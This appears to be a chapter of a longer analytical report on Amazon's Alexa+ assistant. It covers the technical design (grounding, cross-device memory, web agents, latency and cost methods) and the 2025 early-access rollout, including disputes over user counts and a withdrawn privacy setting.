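To answer factual questions, the system retrieves current information and adds it to the prompt, so the LLM doesn't have to rely on its training data. Engineers call this grounding. Amazon's technical post described grounding as a remedy for hallucinations and as the purpose of the company's agreements with news publishers. The same method keeps the model from making up devices. Tran gave the example of an LLM that acts as if a home with five speakers had 67, and sends music to one that doesn't exist.

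### Memory across devices

An LLM doesn't on its own retain information about a customer between conversations, so Alexa+ has to store what it learns and put the relevant parts into later prompts. Some of this comes from what customers tell it, such as a food they dislike, and some from patterns in their behaviour, which it occasionally asks them to confirm. According to Amazon, Alexa+ also has the company's records of what customers have bought, watched and listened to, along with their delivery addresses and payment methods.

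Customers can start a conversation on an Echo, continue it on a phone or in a car and finish it on a computer. Rausch told Heater that his daughter used Alexa.com to study the chemical elements whose symbols don't match their names, and the next morning asked the Echo in the kitchen which ones she had been getting wrong. This presumably works because the memory is tied to the account and stored on Amazon's servers.

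The hard part of writing the prompt is deciding what to leave out. Alexa+ needs a list of the lamps in the house to turn on the lights, but according to Kazuya's transcript, the same list made it worse at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one part caused problems in another. Amazon's scientists had a similar problem in 2023, when several teams trained one model. This time the competing material was in the prompt, so engineers could change it without retraining the model.

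### Using a website as a person would

Uber, OpenTable and Grubhub have APIs that Alexa+ can call directly. Many companies have no API, or have one that doesn't cover everything a customer might want. For these companies, Amazon built what it calls agentic capabilities, which let Alexa+ open a company's website, read it, click and fill in forms.

Rausch's request for an oven repair through Thumbtack was the main example. Panay told Patel that getting almost to the end of such a task is not that hard, but the trickiest parts are authorisation and payment. The first time, a customer without a linked Thumbtack account would scan a QR code on the screen to link one.

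Panay said that Alexa+ does this only on the websites of partners who have agreed to it, because "it's their business". Patel asked why a company that had given permission wouldn't provide an API, which is more predictable. Panay answered that building one takes work that some partners would rather not do.

Patel also doubted that Alexa+ could finish the job if a repairer used Thumbtack only to advertise and didn't take bookings there. He questioned why a food-delivery company would want an assistant between it and its customers, since the company can't advertise or sell extra subscriptions to software reading the page. Panay replied that customers would still choose the services they preferred and that both sides benefited, but he wouldn't discuss the terms. The first problem matters more to customers, because Amazon can't fix it by improving Alexa+.

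On 31 March 2025, the day early access began, Amazon released Nova Act, a model trained to operate a web browser. Developers got a research preview, and the model would also power key features of Alexa+, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon unveils Nova Act*. The Verge's *Amazon nova act ai agent web browser* adds that Amazon said it was already using Nova Act for some of the assistant's online tasks.

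Developers using Nova Act break a job into small commands, such as searching or checking out, and can attach instructions such as "don't accept the insurance upsell". They do this because agents given only a broad goal "still require constant human hovering and supervision", Amazon wrote in its announcement. That seems to conflict with Rausch's statement on stage, less than five weeks earlier, that a true agent needs no babysitting. Both could be true if Amazon prepares each task for Alexa+ in advance, as it could with a repair booked through Thumbtack, but then the assistant could do only the errands prepared for it.

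### Why small errors add up

A task with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If each step works 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to work about 99% of the time, which means eliminating four-fifths of the errors.

Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. One misheard word can spoil several steps at once, and an assistant can catch some mistakes by checking a result or asking the customer. But Tran confirmed that errors compound in a system with as many steps as Alexa's.

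Jassy gave figures in the same range on 1 May 2025, in Amazon's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He said the best agents were 30% to 60% accurate on multi-step tasks, and that Nova Act aimed to raise this to more than 90%. If those tasks had ten steps each, the agents were getting 89% to 95% of the individual steps right. The transcript gives 30% to 60% as the starting point, but TechRadar's *Alexa+ rollout hits major milestone* describes it as an improvement from 30% to 60%. The figures refer to the technology in general, which Jassy called "quite primitive", and do not measure Alexa+ itself.

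Panay's routine should do better than that. It probably has fewer than ten steps, and it uses APIs that Amazon knows well rather than websites, whose layouts can change overnight. But it also locks doors, and customers would not accept a lock that fails one time in ten. Panay told Tuohy that Amazon would not release a feature unless it knew the feature was "100 percent going to get you there". In the same interview he conceded that there is always some risk, which is more realistic for a system built on LLMs.

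One remedy is to use fewer steps. Tran's team combined groups of small APIs into larger ones, so that the LLM had fewer choices to make. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, cutting ten steps to four would raise the overall success rate from 60% to 81%. Tran recommended this mainly for speed, which he said it improved more than anything else the team tried.

### Speed and cost

Reuters reported slow answers and high running costs during the first months of early access. Both problems come largely from how much computing LLMs need. A chatbot user can read an answer as it appears word by word, but someone who asks for the lights expects them to come on almost at once. Rupanagudi said even a complicated request should be acknowledged within a couple of seconds.

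Tran's team began with the usual methods of reducing delay, such as running independent steps at the same time and fetching information early. These weren't enough, so the team looked for ways to save time in the LLMs themselves. The models it used took at least hundreds of times as long to produce a token as to read one, so it was slow to have a model write out its reasoning before acting, a technique called chain of thought. The technique can improve accuracy, but the team used it only in development and turned it off for customers.

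The team also reduced how much text the model has to process for each request. Much of the prompt is the same every time, including the list of experts and the general instructions, and prompt caching saves the model's work on that part and reuses it. Prompt caching is now standard, but it wasn't available when the team started, so they had to develop it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models. It works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the engineers put fixed material first and anything that changes last. The order also affects accuracy, since LLMs give more weight to whatever comes near the end. The engineers also replaced long identifiers with short ones, partly because a code unique to one household would stop the system from reusing its work on another household's "Alexa, stop".

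Another method, speculative execution, runs two models at once. A small, fast model predicts which expert the request needs and starts work while a larger, more accurate model processes the same request. If their choices match, Alexa+ saves time by using the small model's work; otherwise, it discards that work. Tran warned that this is safe only for actions that do no harm or that the system can undo. In Panay's example, Alexa+ could safely look up the door locks based on the small model's prediction, but it shouldn't lock or unlock a door.

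These changes made Alexa+ faster and more consistent but also more robotic, so Tran's colleagues had to allow some variety back in. They wanted "turn on the lights" to have the same result every time, but they wanted responses to "I'm bored" to vary.

Some of the methods save time but cost more to run. For example, when Alexa+ sends a request to several models at once and uses the fastest answer, Amazon has to pay for all of them. Patel, who had watched Alexa+ change some lights from blue and green to a warm yellow, said this was "a lot of data center" for the job. Panay agreed that Alexa+ cost more to run than the original but didn't give a figure. At ten million requests an hour, an extra tenth of a cent per request would come to about $88 million a year.

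Panay expected the cost to fall, partly because of Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed for AI. Jassy said in May that the chip gave 30% to 40% more performance for the money than other chips, but that the price of running AI models still had to come down significantly. Prime members would pay nothing extra for Alexa+, so each request they made would add to Amazon's costs but not to their fees.

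## The first three months of early access, March to June 2025

Early access began on Monday 31 March 2025, the last day of the month Panay had named on stage. Amazon told The Verge that a "small number" of customers would get Alexa+ at first, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025). Six weeks later, journalists were still trying to find a customer who had it.

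### How customers got in

To join the waitlist, a customer signed in to Amazon.com, opened the page about the new Alexa and used a box headed "Alexa+ is coming soon" to ask for a notification. Amazon then confirmed the request by email, according to TechRadar's sign-up guide. When the customer's turn came, Amazon sent an invitation by email and a notice on the device, and the customer had to opt in.

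Early access was free even without Prime, but customers needed an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21 to be selected, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in the US*. The smallest Echo Show did not qualify. The four eligible models cost $149.99 to $399.99 in February, so someone who owned only an Echo Dot had to spend at least $150 to be near the front of the queue.

VICE's *Early Access Alexa+ Is Here, and It’s Only a Half-Promise Half-Fulfilled* pointed out that Amazon's page did not promise access to everyone who owned or bought one of these devices, only a message "once access is granted". In mid-May, the original Alexa was still telling Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar that he was "on the early access list", as it had been for weeks.

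Customers with early access could return to the original Alexa at any time, and could report problems by saying "Alexa, I have feedback". Their existing routines carried over, and Alexa+ could also start routines on a monthly or yearly schedule or in response to the weather. Amazon dropped most Skills, choosing which to keep by how much people used them. This fits its internal forecast of a few hundred Skills.

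### Older devices and mixed households

A customer needed only one eligible Echo Show to get Alexa+ on the other compatible Echo devices in the home, according to The Verge's *Alexa Plus is coming to almost every Echo*. Engadget's *Amazon rolls out Alexa+ to more Early Access users* reported that once the customer activated it on one device, the rest upgraded automatically. Some devices could not run Alexa+, so many homes ended up with both the new assistant and the original Alexa.

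| Device in the home | Assistant after the customer opted in |
|---|---|
| Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21 | Alexa+ |
| Other compatible Echo speakers and displays | Alexa+, without a separate invitation |
| First-generation Echo, Echo Dot, Echo Plus and Echo Spot; Amazon Tap; first- and second-generation Echo Show | Original Alexa, permanently |
| Other makers' products with Alexa built in, such as Sonos speakers and Ecobee thermostats | Original Alexa, with Alexa+ possible later |
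| Fire TV devices and Fire tablets | Alexa+ on compatible models, as Amazon added support |

Amazon spokesperson Kristy Schmidt confirmed to The Verge that the list of unsupported Echo devices was complete, according to *Alexa Plus leaves behind Amazon's earliest Echo devices*. By 2026, an Amazon help page, *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*, also listed the second-generation Echo as unsupported. Owners of that speaker who checked in the spring of 2025 therefore had reason to expect an upgrade.

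A family with an Echo Show 8 in the kitchen and a first-generation Echo Dot in the bedroom therefore had two versions of Alexa. They could tell the Show that it was too cold and expect the heating to come on, but they still had to use the old commands with the Dot, which probably had no access to anything they had told Alexa+ about themselves.

Reports differed on whether Alexa+ would work on standard smart speakers at launch. 9to5Mac's *It's not just Apple Intelligence* said it would not be available on any of them. The Verge had said that it would work on any compatible Echo once the customer owned the right display. Amazon's product page, *All-new Alexa+*, supports The Verge but adds that devices would join "as they become available in Early Access". Some of the first customers may therefore have had Alexa+ only on their Echo Shows for a while.

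### What was missing on 31 March

The Washington Post, which belongs to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, obtained internal documents about the launch. Some of the features Amazon had shown in February would not arrive for two months, the newspaper reported, and others would take longer. They did not "yet meet Amazon's standards for public release". Android Authority gives the fullest list of what customers could not do at first:

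- order a takeaway from Grubhub by talking about what they felt like eating
- have Alexa+ recognise members of the family by sight and remind them of their chores
- brainstorm ideas for a present and order it from Amazon
- have Alexa+ make up a story for their children
- build a shopping list and order from shops
- chat with Alexa+ in a web browser

Amazon internally called the browser version "Metis", according to iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Early Access Debuts, But Key Features Missing For Now*. The same documents described only limited support for Fire TV and the Echo Spot alarm clock.

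Amazon objected to the Post's emphasis but didn't dispute its list. On 2 April a spokesperson told VICE that the company had announced 50 features and that "only a few" were still to come. The six features on the list were 12% of the 50, so Amazon and the Post broadly agreed about how much was missing. But this count gives sending a text message the same weight as a whole website. The delay to Alexa.com mattered more than most, because the site was meant to let people use Alexa+ without an Echo.

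Amazon's case was stronger on errands, since customers could already call an Uber and book a table through OpenTable, two of the actions that were supposed to set Alexa+ apart from a chatbot. But Siegler thought it misleading to call something so limited a launch, and compared it to Apple's piecemeal release of its own AI features.

The feature that let customers upload documents for Alexa+ to read arrived on time, but anyone who tried to delete a document got an error message and had to ask Amazon's staff to delete it. Staff were told in internal emails to warn customers that deletion would not erase all the associated data. They were also told not to say that it would "permanently delete the file", or that nobody else in the home would be able to find information from it.

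The emails, as Android Authority relayed them, did not specify what the associated data was. It may have included facts that Alexa+ had already extracted from the document and stored separately, as it does with dates from a school email. If so, deleting the file would leave those facts in place, and another member of the household might find them by asking a question. That would matter much more for a legal document than for a zucchini bread recipe.

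Amazon expected to fix the fault within a few weeks. It did so at some point, because a later Amazon help page, *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+*, explains how customers can delete attachments themselves in the privacy menu of the Alexa app. The instructions do not cover information Alexa+ has already taken from the files.

### The privacy setting that ended on 28 March

Three days before early access began, Amazon withdrew a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some customers keep their voice recordings on the device, where software turned their speech into text. The setting worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of its customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let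 Echo Users Opt Out*. If Amazon had about 40 million active Echo users, as its leaked 2024 documents imply, fewer than 12,000 people used the setting.

Amazon emailed affected users on 14 March, explaining that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". On 28 March it switched everyone still using the setting to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon's servers would process their recordings and then delete them. *Do You Hear What I Hear* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon would also delete any recordings it had saved earlier and turn off Voice ID, which tells members of a household apart by their voices.

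The loss of Voice ID would extend beyond the 0.03% to anyone who had chosen "Don't save recordings" on any Echo. Amazon had previously warned these customers that Voice ID "may not work", but now it would not work, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Everything You Say To Your Echo Will Be Sent To Amazon*. Without Voice ID, Alexa could no longer give each person their own calendar, reminders and music. Amazon did not say how many people would be affected.

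When Alexa+ on a shared device recognises the voice of a child whose parents have enrolled them, it switches to a children's version with extra content filters. This uses Voice ID, which requires saved recordings, so a family that saved none would presumably need a separate device for the children.

Many critics objected that Amazon was changing products people had already paid for, whether or not they wanted Alexa+. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* made this complaint and noted that in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million for keeping children's Alexa recordings in breach of privacy law. Its Ring subsidiary paid $5.8 million after an investigation found that staff had unrestricted access to customers' videos.

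Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist who has studied how Amazon uses speaker data to target advertising, accepted that an Echo is not powerful enough to run a large AI model. But he told WashU, his university's news site, that companies had more private ways to build such a service, citing Apple's more selective use of the cloud. He mainly criticized Amazon for not being open enough about what happens to the recordings.

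In *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, Reid (2025) saw a commercial motive. An assistant that books flights needs to know each person's preferences, and Voice ID helps Amazon connect preferences to people. She expected Amazon to charge airlines and restaurants for the customers Alexa+ sends them, much as it already charges sellers on its website.

Some of the criticism went too far. A post on Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic, reprinted in beSpacific's *Amazon annihilates Alexa privacy settings, turns on continuous, nonconsensual audio uploading*, described every Echo as about to stop processing audio on the device, but nearly all of them had always sent recordings to the cloud. Jackson inferred from the email that Amazon wanted more voice data to train its AI. The email mentioned only processing, however, and the customers who lost the setting were moving to one under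 which Amazon deletes the audio.

They also gave up less than the name of the old setting suggests. Amazon had already been receiving text transcripts of their commands, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, so the change added only the audio.

This also weakens Amazon's explanation. An LLM works on text, which these three Echo models could already produce. Alexa+ does pick up cues from tone of voice, which requires audio, so the explanation makes sense for people who wanted the new assistant. It makes little sense for those staying with the original Alexa, which had worked without their recordings. More likely, Amazon did not want to maintain a separate version of its software for a few thousand people. One Slashdot reader suggested this, and another replied that Amazon could have left those devices on their existing software.

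### The search for users

Within days of the launch, people began to ask who had Alexa+. Siegler reported that Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, had searched several social networks for two days without finding a user. He joked that Amazon might have released it to one person for one second, just before midnight on 31 March. He still believed that somebody had it, because he found it hard to imagine Amazon lying outright.

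Amazon gave its first user count on 1 May, when Jassy told investors that Alexa+ had reached more than 100,000 users and that people liked it. He described asking it for Italian restaurants in New York and having it book one, according to CX Dive (2025).

On 16 May, Reuters published *Weeks after Amazon's Alexa+ AI launch, a mystery* (2025). Its reporters had looked for Alexa+ users on dozens of news sites, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky, Instagram, Facebook and Amazon's video service, Twitch, and in customer reviews of Echo devices on Amazon.com. They found two people on Reddit who said they had used Alexa+, but neither gave Reuters hard evidence, and the reporters could not confirm their identities.

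When Reuters asked Amazon for evidence of public use, the company pointed to an April TechRadar article that relied on a since-deleted anonymous Reddit post. Amazon declined to put Reuters in touch with any active user and did not explain why there were no verifiable reviews. A spokesperson said the company did not make customers sign nondisclosure agreements, so they were free to discuss Alexa+ publicly.

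The spokesperson gave a new figure, saying that "hundreds of thousands" of customers could now use Alexa+. Some were employees and their families, but the overwhelming majority had asked for access.

Greengart, the analyst who had criticised the restrictions at the unveiling, told Reuters that nobody seemed to have the product. He thought companies often announce products that are almost ready, then find that finishing them takes much longer than expected. Americus Reed, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the long gap after the unveiling made Amazon look worried. He would have given Alexa+ to a few YouTube and TikTok personalities and told them what to talk about, though reviews obtained that way would have been poor evidence that it worked.

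Three sources familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Alexa+ was slow to answer some questions, occasionally made things up and was expensive to run, and that the release was proceeding slowly. The sources were anonymous, but Prasad had publicly named the first two problems in January, and Panay had acknowledged that Alexa+ cost more to run than the original Alexa.

In response, Amazon spokesman Eric Sveum told The Verge that it was "simply wrong" to say Alexa+ wasn't available, and he supplied a picture of the invitation email. Reuters had not said that, as The Verge's *Amazon claims its ‘constantly inviting’ new customers to Alexa Plus* noted, although Reuters had quoted Greengart. Amazon told TechRadar that the release was no different from its other invitation programmes and said "we scale as we learn". It expected to reach "millions over the coming month".

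On the day Reuters published its story, Amazon emailed another batch of customers to say they could activate Alexa+. The emails may have been unrelated to the story, because Amazon had been sending invitations since March and was already increasing their number.

### What the search could establish

For TechRadar's *The curious case of the missing Alexa+ users*, the writer informally asked more than a dozen heavy Alexa users around the country, and none had Alexa+. Such a small sample shows very little. If Amazon had admitted 400,000 of 40 million active Echo users, or about 1%, a random group of twelve would include no one with access almost nine times out of ten.

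The Reuters search covered far more people and is harder to dismiss. If only one in a thousand of Jassy's 100,000 users had posted a video or review, there would have been about a hundred posts. The original Echo went on sale within weeks of its November 2014 announcement, and its owners were discussing it publicly by December.

There are innocent explanations, however. Many of the users in Amazon's new total had joined since 1 May, so they had had Alexa+ for about two weeks at most. Amazon may also have started with people who were unlikely to write about it. Reuters wanted proof and a confirmed identity, which is a sensible standard for a news agency, but most people on Reddit could not meet it without giving up their anonymity, so the two Reddit users in its report may well have been telling the truth.

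It was also unclear what Amazon was counting. The company told Reuters how many customers "have access", but Engadget reported the same figure as the number who had tried Alexa+. Customers who ignored the invitation might still count as having access. If there were many of them, Amazon's total could be correct even though far fewer people had used the assistant and could post about it.

Reuters showed that Alexa+ had left almost no public trace after six weeks, which was very unusual for a heavily promoted consumer product. It could not show that the users didn't exist or check how many there were, since only Amazon could count them. Amazon's refusal to produce even one customer is more revealing than the search. The company had hundreds of thousands to choose from and no secrecy agreements, so it should have found a willing one easily, but perhaps it worried about what that person would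 say.

### One million users in June

By 12 June, Sveum had said that more than a million people had Alexa+, according to TechBriefly's *Over a million users in Alexa Plus early access* (2025). That was roughly ten times the figure Jassy had given six weeks earlier, but short of the "millions" Amazon had forecast in mid-May. Amazon gave TechCrunch the same figure on 23 June, in a report reprinted in Creative Collaboration's *Over a million people now have access to the gen-AI powered Alexa+* (2025). Owners of the four Echo Show models still had priority, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Available for Over 1 Million Testers in the US* (2025).

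The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* (2025) reported that users were now posting on Reddit and Facebook, and that a USA Today columnist had gained early access and written about it under his own name. Nobody at The Verge had access yet, and there were still no formal reviews. The columnist's article shows that Amazon was admitting members of the public, but the figure of one million still came only from Amazon.

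The Verge attributed the slow pace to Panay, who wanted to fix every problem before the full release, according to a Wall Street Journal profile. This is consistent with what the three Reuters sources said. A company that finds its product slow and sometimes wrong has good reason to admit users gradually, and it needs a fair number of them to find the remaining problems.

Sveum also said that nearly 90% of the features announced in February were live. Customers could hold longer conversations, have Alexa+ remember details and documents, set up routines by voice, and use it to find event tickets or a repairer through Thumbtack. He named eight things that they still could not do:

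- jump to a favourite scene on Fire TV
- order groceries hands-free
- order a delivery through Grubhub
- schedule a spa visit
- brainstorm ideas for a present
- set personalised reminders and routines for the family
- create music on request
- use Alexa+ in a browser

If each of these was one of Amazon's 50 features, 84% were live, a little less than Sveum claimed, though he may have grouped some of them together. Either way, the percentage makes the product look better than it was. The missing features included the film scene, the grocery order and the made-to-order song, which Amazon had demonstrated on stage in New York. Grubhub, groceries, presents and the browser had been on the Washington Post's list in March and were still missing more than two months later.

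Sveum said the rest would arrive "over the coming weeks and months". Amazon missed an internal end-of-June deadline for the browser version, according to documents that the Post described in July and PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Web-Based Alexa.com Delayed Again* summarised. Amazon spokeswoman Lauren Raemhild replied that Alexa.com was not delayed and would be available that summer.

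## From one million to tens of millions of users, July to December 2025

In June 2025, just after Alexa+ passed a million users, Sveum said Amazon would make it "even more broadly available over the summer", according to TechBriefly. Alexa+ had millions of users by late July. But Amazon kept the waitlist through the summer and autumn, and from the end of October the sure way to skip it was to buy a new Echo.

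### A summer without a general release

Del Rey received an invitation and used Alexa+ for a few weeks before writing about it on 26 July. Amazon told him that millions of people now had access. The company had not announced a date for a full public launch, and Panay acknowledged that Alexa+ still needed work before it was ready for hundreds of millions of existing users.

Five days later, on the second-quarter earnings call, Jassy gave investors the same figure. He said Amazon was seeing "very positive feedback" and would keep refining the product.

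In mid-May Amazon had expected to reach "millions over the coming month", but on 23 June it still put the figure at just over one million, so it met that forecast between one and six weeks late. Sveum's promise about the summer was arguably kept, because several million users is broader availability than one million, but there was no general release that summer. In the autumn, Tom's Guide's *Amazon is giving away free Alexa+ early access* (2025) reported that Alexa+ still wasn't widely available and that Amazon was sending out invitations in waves. Consumer Reports, whose reviewer got access in October, quoted Amazon as saying only that early access would be "available through at least January 2026".

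### Other Echo models, televisions and tablets

In June, owners of four Echo Show models still had priority, though Amazon planned to extend early access to more Echo devices over time, according to Thurrott. By the autumn, the instructions in Tom's Guide no longer mentioned owning an Echo Show. Customers joined the waitlist, and Amazon notified them when Alexa+ became available on their devices. Compatible devices included the Echo Show 5, the Echo Hub (a control panel for smart homes), the Echo Spot, the 2023 Echo Dot, the Echo Pop and the children's versions of compatible models.

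The Echo Dot and Echo Pop have no screen, so Amazon had presumably made progress on the voice-only version that was unfinished in February. The change also opened early access to far more people.

Once customers had Alexa+ on one device, they also got it on Fire TVs and Fire tablets and in the Alexa app. In its third-quarter results on 30 October, Amazon (2025) said it had brought Alexa+ to a new range of Fire TV devices and launched features for Ring doorbells, which could now respond to visitors.

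The first products from other manufacturers followed during the winter. In its fourth-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed Samsung televisions and BMW cars among the new ways to use Alexa+. The list covers 30 October 2025 to 5 February 2026 and does not date each addition, so some may have come in January.

### The autumn Echo devices

At the end of October, Amazon began selling four Echo devices built for Alexa+: two speakers (the Echo Dot Max and a new Echo Studio) and two displays (a new Echo Show 8 and the Echo Show 11). Buyers received Alexa+ during setup, without having to join a waitlist or be approved.

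This changed the purpose of the device requirement. The February rule also gave people a reason to buy an Echo Show, but it had a technical basis as long as Alexa+ worked better with a screen. In the autumn, two of the four devices that gave immediate access had no screen.

The treatment of older devices is even stronger evidence. If a family on the waitlist owned a 2023 Echo Dot, then bought and set up an Echo Dot Max, Alexa+ would also become available on the old speaker. The old speaker's hardware had not changed, so it could have run Alexa+ all along, and the purchase had let the family skip the waitlist.

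In its post about the Canadian launch, Amazon (2025) said the new devices had more processing power and memory, better sensors and more ability to process data on the device itself. It said these improvements let Alexa+ adapt to customers' needs and fit into their daily lives, and called the new devices "one of the best ways" to enjoy the assistant. A faster chip could well make Alexa+ more pleasant to use, but Amazon's claims, even if true, don't explain why owners of older compatible devices had to wait.

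Letting buyers in at once made practical sense. Someone who pays for a speaker advertised as built for Alexa+ will be annoyed to find the original Alexa on it. Amazon may also have found it easier to support new customers on four known devices than on a decade's worth of models. It had priced Echo devices at or below cost in the past, so it may not have made much money from the sales and may have cared more about getting newer hardware into homes before Christmas.

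Customers had a reason to buy a new Echo they might not need. In January 2026 Rausch told TechCrunch that 97% of the devices Amazon had ever shipped could support Alexa+. Stuff explained that this figure counted devices sold rather than models, and that people might not have to upgrade. Somebody who bought a new Echo at the end of October only to get Alexa+ got it at most about three months sooner, because Amazon ended the waitlist on 4 February.

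The 97% looks hard to reconcile with Amazon's leaked 2024 estimate that nearly 10% of active Echo users owned no device that could run the new assistant. Part of the difference is that the estimate counted Echo users, while Rausch's percentage covered all the devices Amazon had sold, including Fire TV products. A household with several newer devices therefore adds several to Rausch's total, while one with a single old Echo adds only one.

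### The start in Canada

In November 2025, Amazon began early access in Canada, the first country outside the United States to get it. Amazon published the announcement on 20 November and rewrote it on 11 June 2026, when Alexa+ became available to all Canadians. The Canadian early access period lasted less than seven months, compared with ten in the United States.

The rewritten post describes French as new, so Canadian early access was probably in English only. Amazon says Canadians spoke to Alexa in French more than 450 million times in the previous year, and that they interact with Alexa more than half a billion times a month in all languages. On those figures, French makes up about 7% of Canadian use, though presumably much more in Quebec.

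Amazon also had to adapt Alexa+ to Canadian hockey teams, regional expressions and local news from the public broadcaster, CBC. Amazon engineers in Toronto and Vancouver had worked on the underlying system. Canadians could book restaurants through OpenTable, but the post still lists Yelp, Uber Eats, Suno and Tripadvisor as "coming soon". Amazon had included all four in the New York presentation. Unless that list has not been updated since November, Alexa+ could do fewer errands for Canadians than for Americans even after early access ended.

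### What Amazon counted

Amazon never gave a precise total during early access. Its statements went from "hundreds of thousands" to "millions" to "tens of millions", and the verbs it used changed too. In the table below, Amazon's own words are in quotation marks, and the rest is reporters' wording.

Reporters differed slightly even on Jassy's first figure. PYMNTS reported in *Amazon’s Alexa+ Voice Assistant Draws 100,000 Users as Rollout Continues* that Amazon was rolling Alexa+ out to more than 100,000 users, while CX Dive (2025) reported that Alexa+ had reached them. The January statements come from Amazon's post about Alexa.com, the browser version, and from interviews with Rausch around CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas, including Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) and TechCrunch's *Amazon says 97% of its devices can support Alexa+*. The final count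 comes from Amazon's general availability announcement (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | Jassy, first-quarter earnings call | rolled out to more than 100,000 users (PYMNTS); reached more than 100,000 users (CX Dive) |
| 16 May 2025 | A spokesperson, to Reuters | "hundreds of thousands" of customers have access |
| 12 June 2025 | Sveum, to The Verge | over a million people have access |
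| 23 June 2025 | Amazon, to TechCrunch | available for over 1 million testers (Thurrott) |
| 26 July 2025 | Amazon, to Del Rey | millions of people now have access |
| 31 July 2025 | Jassy, second-quarter results release | "we've expanded Alexa+ to millions of customers" |
| 31 July 2025 | Jassy, second-quarter earnings call | "Millions of customers have access now" |
| Early January 2026 | Amazon, post about Alexa.com | "scaled to tens of millions of customers" |
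| January 2026 | Rausch, to Tom's Guide | "We're now well into tens of millions of customers" |
| January 2026 | Amazon, to TechCrunch | "tens of millions" can opt in |
| 4 February 2026 | Amazon, announcement of general availability | "tens of millions joined our Early Access program" |

These phrases describe different quantities. Amazon has "rolled out" or "expanded" Alexa+ to everyone it has invited. People who "have access" or "can opt in" can turn it on, and they include anyone who ignored the email. People who "joined" have presumably accepted the invitation, but some may since have gone back to the original Alexa. The number using Alexa+ in a given week or month would be smaller still.

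The number of customers with access to Alexa+ can be much larger than the number who use it. Suppose Amazon invites 20 million customers, three-quarters of them accept, and half of those who accept use Alexa+ in a given month. Amazon could then correctly say that 20 million have access, that 15 million have joined or that 7.5 million use it. These fractions are invented, because Amazon published neither an acceptance rate nor a monthly total in these statements.

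"Tens of millions" is also too broad a figure to show what share of the people offered Alexa+ joined. In January it referred to customers who could opt in, and in February to customers who had joined. Nearly everyone might have accepted, or 60 million might have had access and 20 million joined. By then Amazon had also begun upgrading some customers automatically, which makes it less clear who counts as having joined.

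Dataconomy (2026) quotes Rausch on "the tens of millions of customers already engaging continuously". He was listing the advantages of Alexa's established presence in people's homes, so he may have meant users of any version of Alexa, including the original, and not just active users of Alexa+. eWeek's *Amazon Brings Alexa+ to the Web With a ChatGPT-Style Interface* noted that Amazon had not disclosed the number of subscribers. Early access was free, so that number would have meant little at the time.

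### Ratios instead of totals

Amazon said in its third-quarter results release that it had "continued rolling out Alexa+" but gave no user count. It instead compared use of Alexa+ with use of the original Alexa, as Jassy did in his opening remarks on the earnings call the same day. Customers with Alexa+ talked to it twice as much as those with the original did and had much longer conversations, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). They also used it on Fire TV at 2.5 times the rate and had four times as many shopping conversations that ended in a purchase.

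Amazon did publish user counts for Rufus, the shopping assistant in its online store. Minutes earlier, Jassy had said that Rufus had 250 million active customers that year and that its monthly users had risen by 140%. The fourth-quarter release put Rufus's total at more than 300 million but again gave no total for Alexa+, even though it was published the day after general availability.

The ratios are harder to interpret than a total would be. People who join a waitlist or buy a new speaker are likely to be keener on Alexa than the average owner. Comparing the same customers before and after they switched would have dealt with much of this problem, but Amazon didn't say whether it had done so. A fourfold increase can also leave a small number if the starting point was low. eWeek cites surveys in which only about 5% of Alexa owners said they had ever bought anything with it, though Amazon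 had said more than half of Echo owners had.

In October, January and February, Amazon reported that people used Alexa+ about twice as much as the original Alexa. This consistency counts in Amazon's favour, because if the early figure had come entirely from enthusiasts, it should have fallen as Amazon admitted millions of ordinary customers. However, rounding could hide a modest fall, and a new product gets extra attention for a while.

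### How fast early access grew

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million. Growth from 100,000 on 1 May 2025 to 20 million by 4 February 2026 is a 200-fold increase in about nine months, or a doubling about every five weeks. Amazon was already using the phrase in early January, so the increase may have taken only eight months.

The growth looks more dramatic than it was because the starting number was small. The total rose tenfold in the six weeks to 12 June, when Amazon was adding about 150,000 people a week. It took almost seven more months to rise at least another twentyfold, but Amazon was then adding about 640,000 people a week on average, more than four times the spring rate.

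Much of this growth probably happened in the autumn. When Tom's Guide asked Rausch in January what had changed most since they last met, about four months earlier, he answered, "Scale, for sure." An autumn rise would also fit the timing of the new Echo devices and the Christmas shopping season, but Amazon gave no user count between the end of July and January to confirm this.

Amazon also said that people worldwide had bought more than 600 million devices with Alexa. Dividing the 20 million users by that number gives about 3%, but this compares customers with devices. One customer may own five devices, and the 600 million include those that people have thrown away, stopped using or bought in countries without Alexa+. If each of the 20 million customers had three working devices, Alexa+ would be on 60 million devices, or about 10% of those sold.

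The number of active Echo users would be a better comparison. Leaked Amazon documents implied that there were roughly 40 million in 2024, possibly only in some countries. Twenty million Alexa+ users would be half that number, and Rausch's "well into tens of millions" suggests a higher share. The share would be lower if some people used Alexa+ only on a television or phone. A figure in that range is consistent with Consumer Reports, which wrote before the waitlist ended that many Alexa users should already have access.

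### Why Amazon could admit people faster

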